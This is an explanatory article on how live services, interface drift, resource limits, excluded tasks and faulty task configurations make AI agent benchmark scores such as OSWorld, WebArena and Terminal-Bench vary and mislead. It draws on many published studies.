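# Hidden variation in AI agent benchmarks: live services, changing interfaces and faulty task setups

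## What an agent benchmark score is made of

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks in software by clicking, typing and running commands. It receives a new view of the screen after each step. An agent benchmark is a set of such tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Developers run an agent on the tasks and publish the percentage it completed. That percentage depends on the agent, the software it acted in and whether each task was sound, though readers usually take it as a measure of the agent alone.

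The environment consists of that software, its data and interface, its network connection and the machine it runs on. A live environment is a website, app or programming interface that someone else runs and can change without notice. A self-hosted environment is a copy that the evaluator runs and can reset to a fixed starting state.

### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, which an agent carries out on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the Ubuntu operating system. In one task, described in a review of the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent has to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above.

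A setup script first prepares the machine. According to OSWorld's documentation, each task has its own file containing the instruction, a list of setup steps and a description of how to judge the result. A copy of these files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes another spreadsheet task with a typical setup, in which the script downloads a workbook to the user's home folder and opens it. The blank-cells task also starts with the spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc, a free alternative to Excel.

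The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the buttons, cells and other elements on the screen. It replies with one or more lines of Python code that move the mouse or press keys, for instance to click a certain pixel. The virtual machine runs the code and sends back a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the agent outputs DONE or FAIL or reaches a step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their experiments.

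One way to fill the blank cells, described in the tutorial *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below*, is to put formulas in helper columns, then paste the original columns over them with "Skip Empty Cells" ticked, so that the formulas remain only in the gaps. This takes a fair number of mouse clicks. Epoch AI notes that an agent could instead do most of the job with a short Python script, and that the evaluation would not penalise it for doing so.

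When the agent stops, a second script prepares its work for grading. In the spreadsheet file on Hugging Face, this script brings the Calc window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S, so an agent that didn't save can still pass. The evaluator's computer then fetches the saved workbook, and the function "compare_table" checks it against a reference workbook. For the blank cells, such a comparison checks whether B1:E30 holds the expected values. OSWorld's graders return a number from 0 to 1, with fractions for partial success, based only on the final state of the machine.

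The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. A task configuration is an instruction, a starting state and a grader together, so the same instruction with a different workbook is a different configuration. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one configuration. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) adds the term "scenario" for a task template with blanks, such as "send [amount] to [person]", from which a program can generate many configurations.

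If an agent attempts N tasks once each and the grader returns verdicts y₁ to y_N, the success rate is their average, (y₁ + … + y_N) / N. Evaluators sometimes have a choice about which tasks to include. Eight OSWorld tasks need a Google Drive account and often fail to start, and OSWorld's running guide allows evaluators to drop them. Its results script divides by the number of tasks attempted, so an agent with 250 full successes scores 69.3% on 361 tasks, but 67.8% on all 369 if it fails the additional eight. Both versions are acceptable under the guide, but evaluators are asked to state which one they used.

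### Three sources of variation

If two people run the same agent on the blank-cells task and get different verdicts, the agent itself may be the cause. A language model picks each piece of its output partly at random, so the same screen can lead to different clicks. D'Oro and colleagues call this action stochasticity and distinguish it from variation in the environment, where different data or a different starting screen gives the agent a different problem.

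Researchers measured the effect of the environment in DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 Android apps that they built themselves. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as the colour theme, and recorded how far the agent's success rate moved in either direction. For Anthropic's Claude, changing the theme, a detail few people would think to report, moved the success rate by 16 percentage points on average. Changing the starting screen moved it by 14. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the environment, because averaging absolute differences also counts the small chance differences between two estimates of the same success rate.

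DigiWorld's evaluators change the environment on purpose, but elsewhere it changes by itself. A change over time is called drift if it alters what a task demands or how the grader judges it. A workbook on a local disk hardly drifts. OSWorld's documentation describes a label for each task that rates the likelihood of drift as low, medium or high, and gives frequently updated websites as the typical "high" case.

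Faults in the task configuration are a third source. If the reference workbook has a wrong value in one cell, an agent that fills every blank correctly still fails. This configuration is unsolvable, meaning that no agent can pass even though the designers intended the task to be solvable. If the setup script downloads the finished workbook by mistake, the configuration is pre-solved, meaning that the starting state would already pass. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, after one of its reviewers inspected every task and another checked a sample.

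OSWorld deliberately includes 30 infeasible tasks, such as a request to change Chrome's interface language to Korean on the test machine. The agent earns credit on these tasks by answering FAIL.

Evaluators can look for faults before they score any agent. An integrity check is an automatic test that a configuration is coherent, feasible and not already solved. A reference solution, a recorded or scripted way of completing the task, shows that success is possible. A do-nothing agent, a test program that takes no useful action, exposes tasks that give credit anyway.

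Drift can also produce a fault. When a website removes a page that a sound task depends on, the task becomes unsolvable even though nobody has changed the task file.

### Why a score table rarely shows them

Anyone who runs an agent twice can see its randomness. Environmental differences and faulty tasks are harder to notice, because a second run on the same machine in the same week usually repeats them exactly. To spot them, a reader would need to know the date, network location, environment version and excluded tasks, and score tables seldom include all of these.

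Even on a desktop benchmark, an agent's score can depend on where it connects from. OSWorld's running guide warns that some websites block automated visitors from certain locations, and that without a suitable proxy (an intermediate server) the affected tasks fail and the score drops.

Versions are also hard to tell apart. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 issues in a July 2025 overhaul called OSWorld-Verified. Most instructions changed, and by Epoch AI's count about another 10% have changed since, but many people still call the revised benchmark "OSWorld". XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website dates a further version, OSWorld 2.0, to June 2026, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists 108 tasks for it. Inspect Evals' *OSWorld* package, a public implementation of the original benchmark, lets users choose between all 369 tasks and a small set of 39. Steel.dev,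 a website that collects published scores, cautions that differences in setup can matter as much as the model.

D'Oro and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.7% on MobileWorld, a benchmark of Android tasks. The team ran 96 of the 201 tasks, a fact given in an appendix but not in the table of results. Forty of the missing tasks needed outside cloud services for which the team had no credentials, and 57 relied on servers that were unstable on its machines. Every model failed the remaining eight, all shopping tasks, in every run, apparently because of a defect in the shopping app. Excluding these tasks was reasonable, but it means the 32.7% isn't comparable with a score from the full benchmark.

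### Noise and bias

The agent's own randomness adds noise to the score, but this noise averages out over many rollouts. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the share of successes in n independent rollouts typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7, that is 14 percentage points with ten rollouts and 1.4 points with a thousand. Confidence intervals show how much of this noise remains.

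Bias is an error that shifts a result in the same direction every time. An agent tested with the faulty reference workbook fails on every run, so a thousand runs produce a result that looks very precise but is still wrong. Unsolvable configurations lower a success rate and pre-solved ones raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

A difference in the environment can add either noise or bias to a score, depending on how the evaluator schedules the runs. Brief outages on random days add noise when the evaluator spreads the runs over several weeks. But if every run happens in one afternoon, from an IP address that a website blocks, the same kind of failure biases the score, and extra runs narrow the error bars without correcting it.

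Comparisons between agents are least reliable when the agents were tested under different conditions. A fault that affects all agents alike may leave their ranking unchanged, but repairing a task helps only the agents tested afterwards. Epoch AI says that corrections to OSWorld's tasks give a false appearance of progress over time. The best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 70.6% in tests that D'Oro and colleagues published in May 2026. Repairs cannot explain most of that rise, because Xie and colleagues found that people completed 72.36% of the original tasks. Most tasks were therefore solvable from the start, and the early agents failed them through their own limits. A gap of two or three points between models tested a year apart is much harder to interpret.

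### How the concern arose

Researchers reported irreproducible agent scores before anyone had explained the causes together. In July 2024, *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton, described widespread problems in evaluations on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The team concluded that these errors inflated accuracy estimates and came from a lack of standard procedures. In May 2026, D'Oro and colleagues at Meta linked two problems in benchmark design. Live services change over time, and nobody checks automatically that each task configuration is possible and not already complete. They warned that such faults end up "silently corrupting aggregate metrics". They rated ten existing benchmarks against five design principles, and none met all five. The most common gap was the lack of an automatic check on configurations.

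Those ratings need some caution because they record whether a benchmark has a checking procedure, not how many of its tasks are faulty. The only benchmark to pass on every point was also the team's own, DigiWorld.

### Live, self-hosted and mixed benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in the research on these problems. Unlike the others, Mind2Web has no running environment. It consists of recorded demonstrations, and the agent predicts the next step that the person took. Online-Mind2Web has agents carry out tasks on live websites.

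| Benchmark | What the agent works with | Tasks | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Recorded web demonstrations | 2,350 | None (recordings) |
| WebVoyager | Public websites, such as Booking.com | 643 | Live |
| Online-Mind2Web | Public websites | 300 | Live |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 812, from 241 templates | Self-hosted |
| OSWorld | Ubuntu desktop and applications | 369, or 361 without Google Drive | Mixed |
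| MobileWorld | Android apps | 201 | Mixed |
| DigiWorld | 15 purpose-built Android apps | 387 scenarios, over 3.2 million configurations | Self-hosted |

OSWorld and MobileWorld are rated "mixed" here because they can run on the evaluator's own machines but still depend on websites that other people control. D'Oro and colleagues class both as fully self-contained. OSWorld's virtual machines connect to the internet, though, and Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of its tasks rely on live data. Xie and colleagues themselves describe graders that fetch current values from the web during evaluation, such as the citation count of someone's paper. The MobileWorld appendix that explains the 105 missing tasks mentions outside cloud services and says that some of the 96 remaining tasks require live internet access.

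## Live services: what differs between two runs of the same test

The same agent can pass a task on a live website in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, even with the same instruction and grader. Websites send different pages to different visitors and block some of them. The evaluator's machine can also run out of memory in one run but not in the next. Researchers have measured several of these effects by changing one condition at a time.

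### How a difference reaches the verdict

Many websites choose their language, currency and web address based on the visitor's location. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest waterproof jacket in an American shop. An agent that connects from Britain may land on the shop's British site, with different stock and prices in pounds. If the grader compares the final web address with a stored one, the agent fails even though it followed the instruction. Visitors from Europe also often see a cookie consent banner first. Clicks on buttons underneath do nothing until the agent closes the banner, which uses one or two of its allowed steps.

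Two runs from the same machine can also receive different pages. In an A/B test, a website's operator randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page to find out which works better, so a button may be in the menu in one run and at the bottom of the page in the next. Personalisation also changes pages, based on what the visitor did before. If an evaluator reuses a browser profile, the shopping basket may still hold items from the last run. On a live website, only the owner can clear what the server has stored.

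Some websites detect automated browsers and show them a block page or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Evaluators differ in how they let the agent respond. Other websites set a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a visitor may send in a given time. An evaluator who runs fifty tasks at once may hit a limit that someone running them one by one would not reach.

Outages and slow pages usually lower a score. If the agent takes its screenshot before the page has loaded, it may click on the wrong thing or give up. But on a deliberately infeasible task, giving up is the right answer, so an outage can also lead the agent to pass without recognizing that the task is infeasible.

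Other differences arise on the evaluator's side. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for running agents on six web benchmarks and lists factors that make results hard to reproduce. Besides live websites, these include software versions, since a new release of Playwright, a program that controls the browser, can change how an agent or a benchmark behaves. Evaluators could freeze every version, but they would then miss bug fixes and security updates. The model can also change, because a company may update a model it serves online without changing the version name. The list also includes the agent's own randomness, which worries the team less, and tasks that vary by design.

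### Location, operating system and browser

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran one agent under five set-ups. The test set had 104 tasks, which they adapted from recorded tasks in Mind2Web to the live versions of the same websites. Each task has several "key nodes", milestones that every route to the goal must pass, such as a list of films filtered by genre. The agent completes a task if it reaches all of them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, so the gaps between set-ups are more informative than the scores.

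| Set-up | Tasks completed | Key nodes reached | Steps per key node |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Windows, Chrome (baseline) | 16.5% | 40.2% | 3.03 |
| Firefox instead of Chrome | 20.2% | 42.1% | 2.79 |
| Linux instead of Windows | 15.4% | 36.5% | 3.33 |
| British IP address | 8.65% | 23.6% | 7.78 |
| Singaporean IP address | 21.2% | 42.3% | 2.95 |

Over three runs of the baseline, the share of completed tasks had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. The drop with a British address is nearly four times as large. The share of key nodes reached fell even more clearly, by 16.6 points against a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference in completed tasks between Linux and Windows is well within the variation between runs. The gains of four or five points for Firefox and Singapore are harder to judge. The four results listed below the baseline all match whole numbers of tasks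 out of 104, which suggests that each comes from a single run, so luck could account for much of these gains.

Pan and colleagues name CAPTCHAs, outages and differences between IP addresses as unsolved problems of live testing, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Another possible cause is a redirect to a British site, since several of the team's example tasks involve American retailers such as Kohl's and Menards. The team preferred to identify key nodes by web address, because a redesign is less likely to change addresses than buttons. A redirect would change the address and could make the agent miss the key node.

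Whatever the cause, moving the agent from Britain to Singapore raised its score by about 12.5 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4 in the main experiment, the kind of difference benchmarks are supposed to detect, raised it by only 6.6. The team advises evaluators to keep the set-up constant.

### Failures added on purpose

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) causes failures deliberately, using a proxy that passes messages between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay or replace a response, so nobody has to modify the agent or the benchmark. To imitate a network error, it waits ten seconds and shows an error page. To imitate a server error, it returns the standard error code 500. It can also hold back a page's JavaScript, the code behind many buttons and menus, for ten seconds, so parts of the page look broken. In each case, the researchers expected a capable agent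 to reload the page, as a person would.

They tested three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One, SteP, attempted 660 WebArena tasks. The other two were WebVoyager's own agent and the demonstration agent of REAL, a benchmark with copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber. The team then repeated the network and server tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after an error.

| Benchmark | No failure | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
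|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Network errors caused the largest drops. On WebArena, the agent took 3.2 steps per task instead of 12.6, because it tended to declare the task impossible straight away. Server errors did less harm, especially on WebVoyager, where the agent's software sends it to Google when a page fails.

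Under server errors, the refresh instruction brought WebVoyager's agent to within a point of its normal score, so most of the failures came from not trying again. The instruction made little difference on REAL. The WebVoyager row calls for some caution, because the paper gives the instruction's gain as 0.25% in its text but 11 points in its table.

Delayed JavaScript lowered scores on WebArena and REAL but not on WebVoyager. WebVoyager's live sites load many more script files, so delaying a few of them had less effect. The effect also depended on the browser-control software. Agents that used Playwright did notably worse once the delay passed five seconds, whereas WebVoyager's agent, which uses Selenium, declined only beyond 30 seconds. A temporary network slowdown could therefore lower one agent's score and leave another's unchanged.

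These agents were weak even without added failures, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to current models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on ten websites that the team built for the purpose. The agents attempted 149 tasks and earned credit for each checkpoint they passed. On undisturbed sites they passed about 54% of checkpoints on average. The researchers then disturbed the same sites in six ways:

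- Adding hidden and decoy elements to the page's code lowered the average to 49.8%.
- Shifting, rotating and resizing parts of the page lowered it to 45.8%.
- Making clicks and text entries fail at random, with a probability of 0.35, lowered it to 46.1%.
- Interrupting the agent with pop-ups lowered it to 43.0%.
- Requiring a double click on some buttons lowered it to 31.3% when the page explained the change, and to 26.2% when it did not.

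Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. Failing clicks cost them about three extra steps per task, and pop-ups slightly fewer.

The disturbances affected some models much more than others. Pop-ups lowered GPT-5.2's score by 15.7 points but Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 4.5. GPT-5.2 was 2.8 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on undisturbed sites and 1.1 points behind it with pop-ups. With 149 tasks, gaps that small could be due to chance. Still, the losses varied so widely that evaluators can't assume disturbances on a website lower every agent's score equally or leave the ranking unchanged.

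### Memory and time limits

Coding benchmarks usually run on the evaluator's own machines, often without a live website, but their scores still depend on how much memory those machines provide. Anthropic's February 2026 engineering article *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processor time, and the benchmark recommends how much of each to provide. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves and the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a brief spike in memory use ended the run. Infrastructure errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard, which uses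 a hosting service that allows short overruns.

The team then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate did not rise by more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict limit.

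Most of that gain came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, which requires fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, this fills the memory before they have written any code for the task. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves and don't need the packages. Extra memory up to about three times the recommended amount made the test more reliable, and beyond that it also made the test easier.

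The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repair tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic has rigorously tested only its own models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless they know the set-ups match.

Chance alone can change an agent's score by several points between runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench, and found that a score based on one run per task varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. Unlike the effect of a fixed memory limit, this variation averages out over repeated runs.

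Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed the benchmark. The release notes for version 2.1 list eight tasks whose resource budgets were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently (Terminal-Bench, 2026). For version 4.0, the maintainers set resources using Anthropic's method and gave agents eight hours per task. They report that leading models now rarely run out of time. They also change the version number when resources change, so that evaluators know to rerun their agents.

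An agent can solve a task and still be working when the time limit arrives. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, examined 81 coding runs cut off by a time limit and found that 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests. Those runs count as successes if the evaluator grades the patch, but as failures if the agent is required to finish. In such cases, the speed of the model's servers can determine whether a run passes. Anthropic noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect formally.

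### Tasks that the evaluator could not run

Researchers sometimes have to drop tasks because of local conditions. D'Oro and colleagues left out 105 MobileWorld tasks for this reason. The cloud services they could not use included Amap (maps) and Stockstar (financial data).

The 57 tasks with unstable servers used Mastodon, a social network, or Mattermost, a workplace chat program. The team ran these servers in containers on its own virtual machines rather than using live services run by someone else, so another team with different machines might have been able to include the tasks. Better machines would not have helped with the eight shopping tasks, which the team believes failed because of a broken callback, a signal that the app should send back after an action.

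Because of the exclusions, scores on the full benchmark are very uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's 32.7% corresponds to about 31 of the 96 tasks. On all 201 tasks, its score would be about 16% if it failed all the excluded tasks, and about 64% if it passed all of them except the eight broken ones. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but narrowing it further requires an assumption about how hard the excluded tasks are.

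Large developers leave tasks out too. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Depending on how a model would have done on the other 23, its full score could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

### Live tool servers and search engines

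Many agents call online services directly rather than through a web page. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for this, and servers that follow it give agents access to tools such as databases and file stores. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on 121 live MCP servers. About 88% of its tasks read live data, and the rest change something on the server.

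The team first had an agent complete each task on the live servers and recorded the responses. It then tested 24 models against the recordings so that results would not depend on when each run took place. The recordings give every model the same conditions but cover only the calls the first agent made. A model that makes a different call receives an error, even if the call would have worked on the live server, so the score can understate the model's ability.

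*LiveMCPBench* (2025) supplies a fixed, checked version of its tools but does not address how to maintain the servers over the long term. A fixed version keeps a tool's own code from changing, but a tool that fetches live data can still return different answers from one day to the next.

Updates to a server can also change how models compare. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents on MCP servers at three stages of change. GPT-5.4's score for fulfilling tasks fell from 7.23 at the early stage to 6.24 at the late stage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar score on the original servers but held up better as they changed, so it went from roughly tied with the other two models to clearly ahead of them.

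Agents tested on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, usually rely on commercial search services, which can change their results without explanation. If a model scores higher than one tested a month earlier, it may be better at research, or the search service may have returned better pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can test the model and the search method separately.

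### Should a benchmark include these conditions?

Slow pages, pop-ups and outages also occur in ordinary use, so a benchmark that removes them may make an agent look more dependable than it is. Kara and colleagues argue that benchmarks "give a false sense of reliability" when they assume that every website works perfectly. Pan and colleagues note that a log of an agent being blocked is useful information about how it behaves in the real world. The results from Bai and colleagues support this view, since people coped with every disturbance and the agents did not.

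This is a good reason to test agents under bad conditions, but it doesn't justify leaving those conditions to chance. With a tool such as WAREX, the evaluator knows which responses the proxy altered and can apply the same kind of failure to every agent. Separate scores with and without failures then show both how capable an agent is and how well it handles them. WebVoyager's agent, for example, scored 42% normally and 30% with server errors.

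Now suppose the websites have the same trouble on their own during an evaluation and nobody records it. The evaluator publishes 30%, and readers can't distinguish this from the score of a weaker agent tested while the websites were working. If the evaluator tests an identical agent the next day, when the websites work again, that agent will appear 12 points better.

Some of these conditions, such as bot detection and rate limits, are less realistic than they seem because the evaluator triggers them. Most people don't browse from a data centre or send hundreds of similar requests in an afternoon, so they are less likely to trigger either. A benchmark can therefore understate how well an agent would work on a customer's own computer.

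The evaluator's software records many accidental failures, and the evaluator then has to decide whether to count those runs. AgentLab, the experiment software that comes with BrowserGym, reruns a failed experiment up to three times, since servers often stop responding and model providers impose rate limits. This is reasonable if the agent had nothing to do with the failure. But an agent can crash its own container by using too much memory, as happened in Anthropic's tests, and leaving out such runs raises the score. If 60 of 100 runs succeed and 6 crash, dropping the crashed runs raises the success rate from 60% to 63.8%, even though the agent has not completed any more tasks.

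Readers can judge such decisions only if the evaluator publishes the test conditions along with the score. AgentLab records the benchmark version, the software versions, the operating system and the time of each study. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues do not mention network location among the recorded items, although it made the largest difference in the WebCanvas experiment. AgentLab can also repeat an earlier run's actions and show how the agent's input has changed. The first few steps are usually the most informative, because the two runs may quickly diverge after an early difference, such as a new banner.

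## How tasks expire and graders break as websites change

A benchmark that relies on live websites changes over months even if nobody edits its task files. Websites remove features and redesign pages, and dates in the instructions pass. Unlike a brief outage, these changes remain when the evaluator repeats the test the next day.

### Three kinds of decay

Some tasks become impossible when a website changes or a date passes. One OSWorld task relied on speedtest.net, a website that measures connection speed, to export its results as a CSV file (a plain-text table). According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the website later removed this export, so no agent could complete the task as written. Similarly, a request to book a room for a particular weekend stops making sense once that weekend has passed, a problem that affects WebVoyager too.

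In other cases the goal stays the same but the steps to reach it change. A redesign might hide the search box behind an icon, or add search suggestions that save the agent some typing. The task then becomes harder or easier, even though the instruction and the grader haven't changed.

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much a website's interface affects task completion. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces in the styles of different eras of the web, and kept the goals and underlying data the same across all six. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that reads both images and text, worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links. It completed 2.6% of the tasks on the worst version and 21.4% on the best. People completed about 97% on every version.

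A redesign can also make a task easier for one agent and harder for another, depending on what each can see. With labelled screenshots, the model's score rose from 2.6% on the oldest interface to 14.2% on the one typical of today's websites. When the model read the page's HTML instead, its score fell from 27.8% to 20.4%. Old pages are often awkward to look at but have simple code, which probably explains the difference. These interfaces differ more than a website usually does after a few months, and the models were small, so current agents' scores may well change less.

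Training on an old version of a website can make an agent more sensitive to change. A smaller Qwen model that Ishmam and Marino trained only on the oldest interfaces completed 23.0% of tasks on those interfaces but 9.7% on the modern ones. Pan and colleagues saw something similar on real websites. MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recordings in 2023, chose the correct next step in the recordings 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live websites in 2024, MindAct reached 25.5% of the milestones and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The age of the training data is only part of the explanation, because scoring against the recordings accepts just one route and counts GPT-4's valid alternatives as wrong. The comparison also covered only 40 tasks.

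Third, a grader can stop working even though the task is still possible. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the agent uses TripAdvisor to find the cheapest New York City hotel for two adults next weekend. The grader locates certain elements on the final page by their absolute XPaths, which give each element's full position in the page's code, such as the second link in the third block of the body. If TripAdvisor adds a banner above the results, the third block may become the fourth. The grader would then find the wrong element or nothing, and could fail an agent that found the right hotel.

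A broken grader can also give credit for wrong work. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, a faulty build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of successful attempts fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

When a website changes, a task's goal may disappear, the goal may become harder to reach, or the grader may break. All three can appear in a results file as a failed run, so someone has to open the website and try the task to find out which happened. Maintainers can replace a broken grader without changing the task, but if the goal is gone, they need a different task.

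### How many Mind2Web tasks expired

Mind2Web's recordings date from 2023, and two research groups later checked how many of its tasks still worked on the live websites. Pan and colleagues did so in 2024, about a year after the dataset's release. They selected 780 tasks, taking a random sample of 601 from the training set and all 179 from one part of the test set. Of these, 96 (12%) had expired. The team dropped another 142 because their instructions were ambiguous or their milestones were hard to define, which left 542.

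Xue, Qi and colleagues randomly sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks while building Online-Mind2Web (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025). They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories, the recorded steps that once led to the goal.

The two groups measured different things, so their figures of 12% of tasks gone after one year and 47% after two can't be compared directly. If they could, they would suggest that decay had sped up sharply, since a steady loss of 12% a year would remove only 23% of tasks in two years.

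Before they started counting, Pan and colleagues left out the tasks most certain to expire, those with time-sensitive descriptions such as specific dates. Xue and colleagues sampled from the original dataset and mention no such exclusion. Their 47% also includes tasks whose recorded route is outdated, even if an agent could still reach the goal another way. They don't report how many tasks had become impossible, so that share could be far below 47%.

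A task can still be solvable when its reference solution is outdated. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, changes in outside software had broken the reference solution for a task called "build-pov-ray", but agents still succeeded in 75% of their attempts. Buchanan and colleagues repaired only the reference solution, and the success rate in the new version was 68.3%.

Pan and colleagues also monitored their 542 remaining tasks for three months by replaying the recorded steps on a schedule. Seven tasks (1.3%) expired, and the recorded route changed in 11 others (2.0%). At a steady 12% a year, about 17 would have expired. Fewer may have expired because these tasks had already survived a year of changes and a careful review, but seven is too small a count to give a precise rate. Repairing the 18 affected tasks took about half as much human work per task as creating them had.

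### OSWorld before and after its release

Most OSWorld tasks use desktop applications, so website changes affect only part of the benchmark, but XLANG Lab still found maintenance much harder than expected. The team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release in April 2024, and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. By July 2025, it had nonetheless collected about 300 reports of faults from outside groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people then spent roughly two months checking and fixing them.

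Changes to websites caused several of the faults. Apple's product comparison page began using different web addresses. The car rental company Budget added CAPTCHAs, and Rentalcars.com began loading parts of its pages later. Airlines changed their search forms. Some websites, such as NBA.com, blocked visitors from certain locations.

Other faults had been there from the start. One task was to join two CSV files, but the instruction did not specify what to do with the header rows, so several results were reasonable. Another task's setup script pressed the down-arrow key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document. If the document had not finished loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent started.

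The 300 reports show that the designers' four rounds of checks missed many problems that outside users later found. No check in April 2024 could have caught a website change that happened in 2025. The total doesn't measure how quickly websites change, and it doesn't mean that 300 of the 369 tasks were faulty, because one task can attract several reports.

### The repairs of July 2025

The team used different repairs for different kinds of change.

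| Problem | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A website changes its page structure | Check the web address instead, or accept an approximate match | Some graders read dates from the address |
| A website blocks automated visitors | Use a proxy or a fixed IP address, or switch to a similar website | Ticketek in place of SeatGeek |
| Dates pass or places become unavailable | Extend the booking period, change the location or calculate dates at test time | Periods of four months became eight or more |
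| A page is likely to change again | Label the task as volatile | A field called "possibility_of_env_change" |

Pan and colleagues also preferred web addresses to page elements. But addresses change too, as the one for Apple's comparison page did, and Xue and colleagues warn that strict rules can fail when this happens.

A substitute website keeps a task usable but may change its difficulty. SeatGeek and Ticketek both sell event tickets, and XLANG Lab describes its substitutes as functionally equivalent, but the two sites have different menus and search forms, so an agent may need to take different steps. Ishmam and Marino's results suggest that such differences alone can change a score. The label for volatile tasks lets evaluators report those tasks separately or check them more often, though it does not repair them.

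The team also had to move the benchmark's starting files and reference answers from Google Drive to Hugging Face. Google Drive temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people used the files, so even a spreadsheet task that involved no website could fail during setup.

Many graders also became more tolerant. Some now accept several correct answers, a range of colours or small differences between images. A grader for text documents now gives scores between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. These changes mostly correct old mistakes rather than drift, but they arrived in the same update as the repairs for drift, so readers cannot tell from a higher score after July 2025 which kind of repair raised it.

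### Grading the answer instead of the page

Another way to protect a grader is to make it depend less on the website. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), an AI judge checks only the information the agent finds, so the agent may use any suitable source. This reduces the effect of a redesign, and the judge can handle answers that change over time. The designers still plan to review the tasks regularly and replace any that become unusable or much harder because a website has changed.

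AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions about the open web, includes only questions whose answers stay the same. Xue and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, though it rules out tasks that need current information. Even when an answer is stable, the sites an agent needs to find it may not work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 AssistantBench runs that had counted as failures and found that in five of them, the agent had met a fault in the environment, such as a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA. One agent looking for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo, then met a CAPTCHA on Google.

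For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues had a language model judge each run from selected screenshots and the list of actions. Their judge is less likely to break after a redesign because it doesn't rely on a particular button or web address staying the same. However, it agreed with human reviewers on only about 85% of runs, so evaluators who use it have to accept some wrong verdicts.

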